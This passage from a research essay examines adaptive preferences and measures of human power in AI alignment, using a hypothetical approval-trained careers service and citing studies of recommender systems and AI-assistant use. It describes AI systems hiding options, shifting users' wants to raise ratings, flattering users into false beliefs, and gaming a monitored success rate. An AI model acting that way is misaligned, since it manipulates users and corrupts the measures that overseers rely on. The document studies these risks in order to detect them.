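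After the ban, Bob thinks farming is better overall than medicine, so he can still compare the two and isn't indifferent between them. Suppose he also still thinks that a doctor does more for the sick, though he now gives this less weight. Medicine then meets all three conditions, so his earlier set contains two essential options and his later set contains one, the same counts as before he adapted.

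| Which careers count as essential | Earlier set against later set, while Bob prefers medicine | Earlier set against later set, once Bob prefers farming |
|---|---|---|
| His current favourite | 1 against 0 | 1 against 1 |
| Every career | 2 against 1 | 2 against 1 |
| Any career that some reasonable person would rank first | 2 against 1 | 2 against 1 |
| Any career that adds to his self-expression | 2 against 1 | 2 against 1, if he still sees something in medicine |

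The last entry depends on what adaptation does to people. Costella argues that on the main philosophical accounts, including those of Elster, Bovens and Colburn, people who adapt change how much weight they give each concern, weigh their concerns improperly, or don't really change their preference at all, while their view of how the options compare on each separate concern stays the same.

She attributes the last of these views to Elster. On her reading, Bob claims to prefer farming but would choose medicine if it became available. This fits badly with her own definition of a preference, which includes being disposed to choose one thing over another when both are available. By that definition Bob has preferred medicine all along, so a ranking based on his actual preferences would always have reflected the ban, and the mistake would have been to believe what he told the interviewer.

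If Elster's fox no longer cares for ripe grapes at all, he has lost a concern, not just given it less weight. The same could happen to Bob. If he stops caring about the sick and nothing else he cares about favours medicine, medicine is worse in every way that matters to him, and his loss disappears. Costella accepts a similar limit to her proposal in the case of a woman in a conservative society who judges a miniskirt worse than a long dress by every standard her society has taught her. Having the miniskirt available might make the woman freer without adding to her self-expression. Costella calls this higher-order adaptation and treats it as a separate problem. But it may be the usual condition of people who have had few options since birth, the people Sen and Nussbaum worried about most.

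A small change in preference can also hide more of a loss than a large one. If Bob comes to think that farming is exactly as good as medicine, medicine adds nothing to his self-expression. If he comes to prefer farming, medicine counts again. Costella defines adaptation as coming to rank an available option strictly above the one lost, which excludes indifference. But a fox who becomes indifferent between grapes and blackberries has hidden his loss too. Costella doesn't claim that self-expression is all there is to freedom, so a fuller measure could record the loss in some other way.

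Her proposal does suggest a question that an employer could ask without working out which of the office worker's preferences are reasonable. He could ask whether there is anything about the manager's post that she would like better than her present job. She may say that the pay is better, or that she would enjoy training people, and still sincerely prefer the job she has. That answer would show that she still sees the post as a real alternative, which a question about satisfaction would not reveal. If she says there is nothing, he learns much less, because she might say that whether or not she had adapted.

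### Power without wants

Elster argued that adaptation reduces people's freedom and welfare but not their power. Suppose a minister could block a law, but she comes to support it because she expects it to pass anyway. She still has the power to block it, whatever led her to change her mind, because power depends on what she could bring about if she tried. If power meant getting what one wants, a politician who always came round to whatever parliament was about to decide would seem to be the most powerful person in the country. Elster notes that philosophers call this the problem of the chameleon.

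Some AI researchers worry that people will gradually lose control as they hand over decisions to AI systems, and some propose making these systems protect human power directly. A system that tried to do this by giving people whatever they currently wanted could run into Berlin's problem, so these researchers have looked for measures of power that don't depend on current wants.

The best-known of these measures is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry into future states of the world. Information theorists call this maximum channel capacity. If a panel has eight buttons and each reliably lights a different lamp, a person can choose among eight outcomes, so her empowerment is 3 bits (2³ = 8). If every button lights a lamp at random, her empowerment is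 0 bits, however many buttons there are. If there are two buttons and two lamps, and each button lights its own lamp nine times in ten and the other lamp otherwise, her empowerment is about 0.53 bits.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, note that the definition of empowerment doesn't mention goals. Empowerment is calculated from whatever behaviour would carry the most information into the world, even if nobody would behave that way. So a person's empowerment can't change merely because her wants do. Bob's empowerment is 1 bit when he can choose between two careers and 0 when he can only farm, and it stays at 0 when he comes to like farming.

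Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed a case that shows a drawback of this protection. A person has one of four goals and three steps in which to reach it. A robot can either give her a board with seven switches but block her from reaching any of the goals, or freeze the switches and let her go to whichever goal she likes. With the board, she has eight possible moves at each step, since she can flip one switch or do nothing. Over three steps she can produce 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different sequences of events, which is 9 bits of empowerment. With the switches frozen, she can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none of them, so she can produce only 13 sequences, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that tried to maximise her empowerment would therefore give her the board, even though she couldn't reach any goal.

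This is the same flaw that the simple count has, on a larger scale. Adaptation can't hide a loss if a measure leaves out people's current wants, but a measure that also leaves out everything they could want gives the switches as much weight as a career.

Low empowerment is still informative. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that nobody can have a high chance of attaining each of many separate goals without substantial empowerment. If a person can attain any one of eight goals with certainty, and no outcome satisfies two of them, she must have at least 3 bits of empowerment. If she has only 1 bit, she can't be certain of attaining whichever of the eight she chooses, however contented she is. But as the board shows, having 9 bits doesn't guarantee that she can attain even one.

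### Goal-attainment power

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham therefore brought goals back in without asking which ones people have. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take their inspiration from Sen's capability approach. They start with a wide set of goals that a person might conceivably have. For each goal they estimate the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it, reduced a little for delay. Her power is then

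log₂ Σ Cᶻ,

where C is this probability for one goal, z is a number greater than 1, and the sum runs over all the possible goals. They suggest setting z at 2.

Raising the probabilities to an exponent z rewards reliability. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), compares a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can only choose between two coin tosses. With z set at 2, the first person has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. The second can get each of four possible results with a probability of one half, which gives log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Without the exponent, both would have scored 1 bit.

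Heitzig and Potham leave people's actual goals out of their measure of power because those goals change and an observer often can't infer them from behaviour. Leaving them out also keeps the measure from changing when people's wants adapt. Suppose a woman could certainly attain any one of eight goals, such as eight careers. Ignoring delay, her power is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A new law then puts six of the careers out of her reach, and her power falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If she later stops wanting those six, her power is still 1 bit, because the measure uses the probability that she would attain each goal if she pursued it, and those probabilities haven't changed.

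This measure also gives the sensible result for the switchboard. With four goals and the robot's help, the person scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With the board, she can attain none of them and gets the lowest possible score.

Adaptation can still affect the score indirectly. Unlike empowerment, goal-attainment power depends on how people would really behave, including their mistakes, habits and social norms, so more options don't always mean more power on this measure. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, a person who chooses less reliably as the menu grows can have about 2.3 bits with ten options but only 1.5 bits with a hundred. Suppose the girl who has grown up thinking that school is for boys has two goals open to her, and one is going to school. If she would certainly attain either goal by trying, she has 1 bit. But if, because of her upbringing, she would manage to enrol only half the time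 even if she wanted to, her power is log₂(1 + ¼), or about 0.3 bits.

In her case the measure shows a further loss where a satisfaction survey would show none. It also partly captures Nussbaum's idea that inner readiness is part of a capability, without requiring the girl to value school already. But an assessor would need a good model of what she would do if she wanted something she has never wanted, and such a model is hard to check. So far Heitzig and Potham have worked out their measure's consequences in small, stylised situations, where they could specify how people behave.

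The group's score gives the most weight to the people with the least power. Each person with a power of I bits adds 2⁻ᴵ to a total, and the group's score is minus the base-2 logarithm of that total, if we use the simplest value for how strongly to oppose inequality. Two people with 3 bits each give a total of ⅛ + ⅛ = ¼, so the group scores 2 bits. If one of them falls to 1 bit, the total rises to ⅝ and the score drops to about 0.7 bits. Even if the other person became all-powerful, the total would still be at least ½ and the score could not exceed 1 bit, so that gain would not make up for the first person's loss. The score is the same whether or not the person who lost power complains. By this measure, the fox's lack of options is a reason to attend to him first, whatever he thinks of the grapes.

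### Putting current wants back

An AI system that knew nothing about what people wanted might be safe but not very helpful. It would be as likely to help Bob become a fisherman as a doctor. As a middle course, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the system learn which goals a person is likely to have and replace the plain sum over goals with an average weighted toward the likelier ones. They don't work out how this would affect someone whose wants adapt, but the calculation is easy for the woman with eight careers.

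At first she is equally likely to want any of the eight careers, so each has a weight of ⅛. She can certainly attain any of them, so the average is 1 and her score is log₂ 1 = 0, the highest possible on this shifted scale. When the law closes six careers, the two that remain have a combined weight of ¼, and her score falls to log₂ ¼ = −2 bits. Once she stops wanting the closed careers, the two open ones have a weight of ½ each, the average is 1 again, and her score returns to 0.

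| | All eight goals count equally | Goals weighted by her current wants |
|---|---|---|
| All eight careers are open | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Six are closed, and her wants haven't changed | 1 bit | −2 bits |
| Six are closed, and she wants only the other two | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Both measures show the same loss of 2 bits when the law changes. But once she has adapted, the weighted score returns to its starting value, although she has regained none of the six careers. Because every career in the example is either certain or impossible, the weighted average is the probability that she can have the career she wants. Berlin rejected this as a measure of freedom, and taking its logarithm doesn't help. If she had lost interest in the six careers before the law closed them, the weighted score would have stayed at 0 throughout.

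A system that learned slowly would show the loss for longer. Suppose her wants adapt at once, but each year the system closes only half of the gap between the weights it uses and her actual wants. Its score for her would be −2 bits at first, then about −0.7 after one year, −0.3 after two and −0.1 after three. The measured loss would nearly disappear within a few years, although nothing had reopened. If the system always kept half of its weight on the original eight goals, spread equally, the score would settle at about −0.7, roughly a third of the original loss. A system that follows current wants more closely will therefore miss more of an old loss.

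The unweighted measure avoids this only if the set of goals stays the same. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the set from what language models have learned about the goals people generally have. Nobody would then need to find out what any particular person wants, but people in general can adapt too. If someone drew up the set again a generation after the law changed, using only the goals people then had, it might contain just the two open careers. By the new set, the woman would have 1 bit and so would her grandmother, who could have had any of the eight careers, so the comparison would show no loss. Drawing reasonable preferences from a population that had forgotten about medical schools led to the same result for Bob.

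Heitzig and Potham recognise that whoever specifies the goals could get them wrong or manipulate them, for example by including many minor variations on one goal and only one version of another. They describe an alternative that needs no separate list, because every possible state of the world counts as a goal. Nobody's wants can affect such a set. But if we applied the idea to complete sequences of events in the switchboard case, each of the 512 sequences would be a goal that the person could attain for certain. The useless board would again score 9 bits, and the robot's help would score 3.7.

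## How could an AI system narrow people's options and leave them content?

Legislators decided to close six of the woman's eight careers by law, but an AI system might close options without anyone deciding to, if its developers train it to win people's approval. Many systems already get some form of approval. Recommender systems, which choose the next video or article in a feed, learn from clicks, and chatbot users can rate an answer with a thumbs up or down.

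### Training for approval

Suppose that people in a town find work through an AI careers service. Eight careers are open, and equal numbers of people want each one. The system is good at placing people in bookkeeping and farming, and 90% of the people who want those careers rate it well. It is bad at the other six, where only 40% do, so its overall approval is 52.5%. These figures are invented, but they show how the process could work:

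1. While trying out variations, the system stops mentioning the six careers it handles badly.
2. Approval falls to 30%, because only 10% of the people who want one of those six now rate it well.
3. People who can't get those careers gradually stop wanting them and turn to bookkeeping or farming.
4. Approval rises to 90%.
5. Training reinforces what the system was doing when approval was high, so it keeps mentioning only two careers.

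Whether the last step happens depends on how many months of ratings the training adds together. Suppose people's wants stay the same for two months and then change completely. The narrowed service earns less total approval than the old one over the first three months, but more over the first four. The system will learn to bring the six careers back if it is trained on each month's ratings separately, and to leave them out if it is trained on a whole year's ratings together.

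Approval could also reach 90% without anyone changing their mind. If everybody who wanted one of the other six careers gives up on the service, only the would-be bookkeepers and farmers are left to rate it. So a rising rating doesn't show that people's wants have adapted or that the service has improved.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a formal model of this kind of situation. Standard models of AI decision-making assume that a person's wants are fixed. This one adds a second thing that can change, and uses the expression

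T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

for the probability that an action a, taken when the world is in state s and the person's wants are θ, leads to a new state s′ and new wants θ′. The same event can then score differently depending on whether we judge it by the old wants or the new ones. Closing six careers looks bad by the wants people had before and good by the wants they have afterwards, which is the difficulty Elster found in judging the Industrial Revolution. The paper shows that existing methods of aligning AI systems with human wants may systematically reward questionable influence on those wants.

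Economists who infer welfare from choices have a similar problem. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system may get very good at meeting wants that it has helped to create, strengthen or narrow. This warning is theoretical and isn't evidence of how often real systems do this.

### Is it manipulation if nobody intends it?

The careers service has features of both sour grapes and manipulation, which Elster distinguished. A user's wish to be a nurse fades without her noticing because she can't satisfy it, as in sour grapes. But the system withholds nursing as an option because her change of heart raises its ratings, which resembles manipulation.

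Elster found no mechanism in accounts that explain poor people's resignation by its usefulness to the rich. Training also supplies such a mechanism, because contented users give good ratings, and good ratings reinforce the behaviour that made those users content with less. A shop that stocks only what sells creates a weaker form of this feedback. Lukes suspected that feedback of this kind might exist in some societies, and it can occur without a ruler planning it.

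Other definitions of manipulation don't depend on intention. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change from permissible preference change and from manipulation, and review several tests for telling them apart. Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice. A list of careers that gets shorter without the user being told could fail that test, whatever its designers intended. But a draft of the European Union's AI Act prohibited "subliminal techniques" that distort people's behaviour and cause them harm. A short list isn't subliminal, and a user who is happy as a bookkeeper would find it hard to show that it had harmed her.

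Franklin and colleagues also want to consider people's preferences about how their preferences change. The careers service could ask its users whether they would accept a system that gets better ratings by leading them to hope for less. Even a woman who no longer wants to be a nurse can say no.

Elster's distinction therefore still describes where the change in wants happened, but it no longer settles who is responsible for it. To judge responsibility, it helps to ask whether the system would keep hiding the six careers if doing so stopped improving its ratings. If a software fault had hidden them regardless of ratings, people would merely have adapted to an accident. But if they stay hidden because this improves the ratings, the people who chose to reward approval have some responsibility for the result, especially once they know it can happen.

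### When both kinds of measure miss the loss

If six of the eight careers simply close, goal-attainment power with equal weights still shows the loss after users' wants have adapted. So removing options isn't enough to make both kinds of measure miss the loss. At least one other condition has to hold, and there are four likely candidates.

| Condition | In the careers service | Why an option-based measure may show no loss |
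|---|---|---|
| Trivial variants replace the lost options | Six careers disappear and six versions of bookkeeping appear | The measure counts goals without asking what they are worth |
| The options exist, but the system never shows them | Hospitals still hire nurses, but users never hear about it | The measure assumes that people would find any option they wanted |
| People lose the skill to use the options | Users forget how to apply for a job by themselves | The measure relies on what they could once do, or counts the system's help as their own ability |
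| The list of goals comes from current behaviour | Developers list only the careers people now ask for | The lost careers are no longer on the list |

**Trivial variants.** Suppose bookkeeping and farming remain open, but the six lost careers are replaced by six new goals, each to keep books at a different one of six identical desks. A user can attain any of these eight goals with certainty, so her unweighted score is still log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham built this into their measure with an axiom they call neutrality, which makes a person's power depend only on how attainable her goals are, not on which goals they are. They wanted to rely on the structure of a situation rather than on a system's understanding of what things mean. Empowerment doesn't register the loss either, because she can still choose among eight distinguishable outcomes, which also gives 3 bits.

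The score that weights goals by her current wants changes as it did when the law closed six careers. It first falls to −2 bits, then returns to 0 once she wants only bookkeeping and farming. It would also return to 0 if she grew fond of particular desks, because she can have any of those too.

| | All goals count equally | Goals weighted by her current wants |
|---|---|---|
| Eight careers are open | 3 bits | 0 bits |
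| Six desks have replaced six careers, and her wants haven't changed | 3 bits | −2 bits |
| Six desks have replaced six careers, and her wants have adapted | 3 bits | 0 bits |

After she adapts, both scores are the same as they were at the start. This result depends on the desks being on the list of goals and becoming available only when the careers close. If the list contained only the original eight careers, the unweighted score would fall to 1 bit. If the desks had been available all along, it would fall from about 3.8 bits (log₂ 14) to 3. Developers could also count near-duplicates as one, but someone would then have to decide which differences matter to people, and a stamp collector might care which of two nearly identical stamps she owns.

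If nursing is still open but the system never mentions it, the score depends on what the measure assumes about users. If the developer assumes that anyone who wants to be a nurse will find out how, the score is still 3 bits. If users would enter an unmentioned career they wanted only one time in ten, the correct score is log₂(2 + 6 × 0.1²), or about 1.04 bits. Goal-attainment power can therefore reflect the loss when options are hidden, if it uses a realistic model of what people know. Empowerment can't, because it is calculated from the best use anyone could make of the situation.

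But hiding options isn't always a loss, even on Heitzig and Potham's measure. People choose less reliably from very long menus, so a system that maximised the measure would offer a limited number of options, and more of them to people who choose more reliably. That seems sensible, since few job-seekers would want to see ten thousand vacancies. However, the measure is neutral, so it gives the system no reason to prefer one set of equally attainable options to another. If developers leave that choice to approval ratings, the system may offer the careers that are easiest to get people to like.

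**Lost skills.** A user may be able to enter any of the eight careers with the system's help, but after years of relying on it she would succeed only half the time by herself. Her score is 3 bits with the system and log₂(8 × ¼) = 1 bit without it. A score measured while the system is working doesn't show this 2-bit loss. Heitzig and Potham suggest making a system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even against human power. It would then have a reason to keep people able to manage without it.

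Losing a skill can also change what people want. Franklin and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to prefer activities they find easy, so someone who has forgotten how to write an application may come to dislike writing them. Her score on a preference-based measure would then recover, because she would have less desire to do what she no longer can.

A new list of goals can hide an old loss, as it did for the woman and her grandmother, and this can happen in less than a generation. A service that updates its list every month from users' requests could drop a career from the list within a year if users stopped asking about it. Its developers would still see the loss if they compared today's score with the one they calculated last year, but not if they recalculated last year's score with the new list or reported only the share of listed goals that users can attain.

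Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce "convenient" but inaccurate sets of goals and models of human behaviour. This warning applies to all four conditions. If a system scores well on a convenient set of goals, or with a model that overstates what its users can do, its developers have no reason to look for a better set or model.

### Simulated users

Computer scientists began studying this kind of feedback in recommender systems, before chatbots were widely used. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out that a system that predicts clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. The incentive to change users may have no effect on a system whose training is based only on immediate results. The researchers call such an incentive hidden, and they studied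 what would reveal it.

In one of their tests, a program played a repeated game against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earned a full point more in the next. A program trained to maximize only its current-round score should always defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. The programs now often learned to cooperate, giving up points in the current round to improve their position in the next. In a different test without population-based training, a program using Q-learning, a common training method, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

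Judging the careers service on each month's ratings was supposed to keep it from exploiting changes in what people want. But Krueger and colleagues showed that a second round of training, which engineers might add just to tune the first, can undo this protection even if nobody changes the goal.

They also simulated a news service. Showing users an article made them more interested in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the system more accurate than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience changed faster too, and typically ended up as a single type of user. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when the system was above about 60% accuracy, and caused less below that level. If the same is true outside the simulation, a system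 could appear harmless in early tests and start to change what people want only as it improves.

The simulation shows that if news articles change readers' interests, the choice of training method can determine how far a system exploits that effect. The researchers built those changes into the simulation, so it isn't evidence that articles affect real readers this way.

A recommender may gain by shifting people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, either because there is more material for those tastes or because strong tastes lead to more clicks than mild ones. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a group of users with a model of changing preferences from earlier work. A system trained to maximise long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point. A system that optimised only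 for the next click did the same to a lesser degree. When a recommender picked items at random, preferences stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

To score these shifts, Carroll and colleagues asked how much people would have enjoyed the items they chose if their preferences had developed in a way we have reason to trust. Suppose a woman values the videos she watches at 8 out of 10 after a year with a recommender, but would have valued the same videos at 3 after a year of random suggestions. The gap of 5 is a warning sign, even if she is pleased with the videos. On this kind of measure, the long-term system did 35% worse than the one that considered only the next click. That system did 40% worse than one penalised for shifting preferences.

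In these simulations, people's wants narrowed and the systems benefited. Every item stayed in the catalogue, but the systems changed which ones people saw, so any loss of options was hidden.

### People using AI assistants

In the largest study of real users, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, in one week of December 2025. They looked for three ways an assistant might disempower someone: encouraging false beliefs, making moral judgements in the person's place, and taking over decisions and actions that ought to express the person's own values. They usually couldn't tell what people's values were, so they mostly measured the potential for harm rather than the harm itself.

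Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, encouraging false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But when the researchers included moderate cases of any kind, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% in software development. Some people asked the assistant what to say to a partner and sent its words unchanged, in exchanges of dozens of messages. In 0.018% of all conversations, there were signs that someone had acted in a way that didn't express their values. Some of these users regretted it immediately and said things like "it wasn't me".

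Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment. Ratings were still above average when users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted against their own values. Low ratings can therefore reveal harm only when users notice it.

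These ratings don't show that disempowering answers caused the approval. People chose whether to rate a conversation, each rating covered the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. The researchers also found that the flagged patterns became more common during 2025, but they couldn't separate changes in the assistant from changes in who gave feedback and how openly people wrote about their troubles.

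Higher ratings don't necessarily lead training to reinforce the behaviour either, so the last step of the careers example may not happen. Developers often train a separate program, called a preference model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and then use its scores as a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generating 32 answers to each. Selecting answers by the model's scores barely changed the share of disempowering ones. This model had been trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may have partly offset the effect of users' approval.

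The study also can't show whether anyone's options narrowed. It defines disempowerment in terms of a person's beliefs, values and actions within whatever situation she is in, so even a prisoner can be empowered. It leaves for future work the cases in which AI narrows the range of actions available to people. It doesn't count every lost skill as disempowering, and gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. A measure based on options might also show no loss there, as long as GPS is working. One group of users seemed to depend on the assistant for much more, asking for guidance before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first, though a single conversation can't show whether they had once made such decisions alone.

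Sharma and colleagues summarise several smaller studies that each cover part of the process. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that talking to a sycophantic assistant, one that flatters people or agrees with them too readily, made people less willing to repair a conflict with somebody else. This change in willingness might narrow their options later. If an assistant persuades a woman that she was right in a quarrel with her sister, she may stop wanting to make up, and a year later her sister may no longer be willing. The option would then have closed because her want changed, the reverse of what happened to the fox.

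Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write with language models that favoured one side of an issue, and found that this shifted the opinions in what they wrote. Studies in 2024 by Anderson and colleagues and by Padmakumar and He found that AI assistance can make different people's ideas or writing more alike. These two studies show narrowing in what people produce, but not that people had fewer options for what to write or that what they wanted to write had changed.

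Two randomised trials from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, found no clear long-term benefit to well-being from sustained use of AI, which is a reason to doubt that the process leaves people content. People may give an answer a thumbs up without becoming more satisfied with their lives, just as the Germans who became poor didn't adapt simply because time passed.

In the simulations, the systems gain by changing what users want, but those users are artificial. The studies of real people show changed willingness or opinions, more uniform writing, and approval of some potentially disempowering conversations. None shows the same people losing options, ceasing to want them and becoming more content as a result. To find that, researchers would have to follow individual users over time and record what they could do as well as what they asked for.

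### Giving the options back

The careers service could test for hidden losses by restoring the six careers to a random tenth of its users. It would have to show them the careers, help them apply, and continue long enough for old wants to return. If 20% of this group then pursued one of the six, compared with 1% of everyone else, this would show that the narrow list had been keeping about a fifth of users from careers they would otherwise have pursued. As with any test that changes people's options, some of those who pursued one of the six might have learned something new instead of recovering an old want.

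Such an experiment can also help test most of the four conditions. It can show whether people prefer real careers to extra desks, whether they would use options they haven't been seeing, and whether they pursue goals missing from the list. It works less well for lost skills, because people may need training before they can use a restored option. If the whole town has forgotten about nursing, a few people who see it on a list may also decide that it isn't for people like them.

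If the old wants came back completely, and the system was still bad at placing people in the six careers, approval in the restored group would fall back towards 52.5%, while everyone else's stayed at 90%. A manager who looked only at approval would conclude that giving people more options had hurt them. The service would need to decide beforehand to judge the result by what people pursued, and to treat dissatisfaction as a possible sign that people had stopped adapting their wants to limited options.

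### Recording what people wanted before

Alternatively, the service could ask new users what they want before they have seen any recommendations, and compare this with what they want later. Carroll and colleagues consider using initial preferences as a standard, but call the proposal "very crude" because every change would count as suspicious, even that of a boy who wanted to be a train driver at eight and an accountant at thirty. Their alternative standard is the preferences people would have developed with random recommendations. This allows for ordinary changes, but researchers have to estimate those preferences from a model or from a group of people who actually get random recommendations.

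Rewarding a system for keeping people's preferences close to the record is also risky. Krueger and colleagues observe that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. A careers service with an incentive to preserve them might discourage a would-be farmer from visiting a hospital in case she decided to become a nurse. Krueger and colleagues instead tried to remove the incentive to change preferences. Their method, context swapping, rotated several learning programs through separate copies of the same environment, so that a program that changed its surroundings would move on before it could benefit. This worked well in their simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

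A baseline record is most useful for people who formed their wants before the system arrived. A child who has used an AI tutor since she was five has no earlier preferences to record.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make a more ambitious proposal. They accept that AI systems will influence what people want and try to govern how the systems do it. They argue that preferences come in layers, which include passing urges, practical goals, a sense of identity and general values. They also argue that all these layers change over time, and that people form them partly through interaction, including with whoever asks about them. For example, people view a medical treatment more favorably when a researcher describes its results in terms of survival instead of deaths. Even a careful record of what someone used to want therefore depends partly on how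 the questions were worded.

Kanwal and Tran conclude that alignment should be a matter of control over time. They think developers should regulate an AI system's influence so that people's values develop in a way that is coherent, endorsed by those people on reflection, based on sound knowledge, protected by limits from manipulation, and empowering under uncertainty.

A woman who has settled for bookkeeping could meet the first three of these requirements. Her wants may be coherent, she may endorse them wholeheartedly, and she may know that nobody will train her as a nurse. Whether she has been manipulated depends on whether manipulation needs a manipulator, which is unsettled. Only the empowerment requirement directly concerns her options. To apply it, developers would need a measure of what she can do, and that measure could fail under any of the same four conditions.

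The idea of layers may be more useful for detecting adaptation. Clicks and thumbs up mostly reflect passing wants, whereas sour grapes may change a person's practical goal without changing the value behind it. If a bookkeeper no longer wants to be a nurse but still says that caring for the sick is the most worthwhile thing to do, the service has a reason to check whether nursing is on its list. Looking for this kind of mismatch would miss people whose values have adapted too.

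Kanwal and Tran's approach also makes somebody responsible for shaping other people's wants. They point out that schools and public health campaigns already do this deliberately. But people can usually see what a school or campaign is trying to do, while an AI system that adjusted each user's wants separately would be much harder to inspect.

### Monitoring success in the logs

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a number that developers could calculate from records of how people use a system, which they call a satisfaction floor. It is a lower limit on how much an observer could learn, from what happened, about which goal a person was pursuing. If people's goals make no difference to what happens, there is nothing to learn. The calculation needs two statistics: P, the share of attempts in which people attain the goal they were pursuing, and K, the average number of listed goals that come true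 in each attempt, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. With N goals on the list, the floor is

P log₂[P ÷ (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P) ÷ (1 − K/N)].

This compares how often people attain their goal with how often a goal picked at random from the list would come true. Suppose the careers service records 800 attempts, 100 for each of eight careers. In each group, 90 people succeed and the other ten end up in a different career on the list, so P is 0.9 and K is 1. A career picked at random would match the outcome one time in eight, so the floor is about 2.25 bits.

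A year later, everyone has adapted. There are again 800 attempts, but now 400 are for bookkeeping and 400 for farming. In each group, 360 people succeed and 40 end up in the other career. The success rate is still 90%, and each attempt still leads, on average, to one career on the list. If the list hasn't changed, the formula again gives 2.25 bits, although people now pursue only two goals instead of eight.

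That second figure is wrong because the formula assumes that people are equally likely to pursue any goal on the list. When they pursue only two, in equal numbers, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about which one a person is pursuing. If the developers notice this and shorten the list to two careers, the formula's lower bound falls to about 0.53 bits.

| | Success rate | What the formula gives | Most that anyone could learn about people's goals |
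|---|---|---|---|
| People pursue eight careers, with eight on the list | 90% | 2.25 bits | 3 bits |
| People pursue two careers, with eight still on the list | 90% | 2.25 bits, which is not valid | 1 bit |
| People pursue two careers, with two on the list | 90% | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |

Developers should therefore report how many different goals people attempt, and how evenly attempts are spread among them, alongside the floor and the success rate. If the number of professions people attempt fell from eight to two, the service could investigate the six that disappeared. The fall wouldn't prove that anyone had adapted, since those six might have become unattractive for good reasons, but restoring them as options for a random group could show whether people still wanted them.

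The floor can also be above zero when the service never gives people the career they pursue. Suppose there are eight careers, and the service always places each person in one they were not pursuing. P would be 0, but the formula would still give about 0.19 bits, because an observer could rule out the career each person ended up in as the one they had pursued. A positive number therefore counts in the service's favour only if people succeed more often than they would by chance.

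Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that the result depends on how accurately the labels identify what each person was trying to do. A woman who would have liked to be a nurse but asks for bookkeeping because she has never seen nursing offered will appear in the logs as a success. They also recommend using the floor to monitor a system and not to train it, because rewarding a system for its score makes the score unreliable. For example, if developers rewarded the careers service for its success rate, it could raise that rate by leading people to attempt only the careers it was already good at providing.
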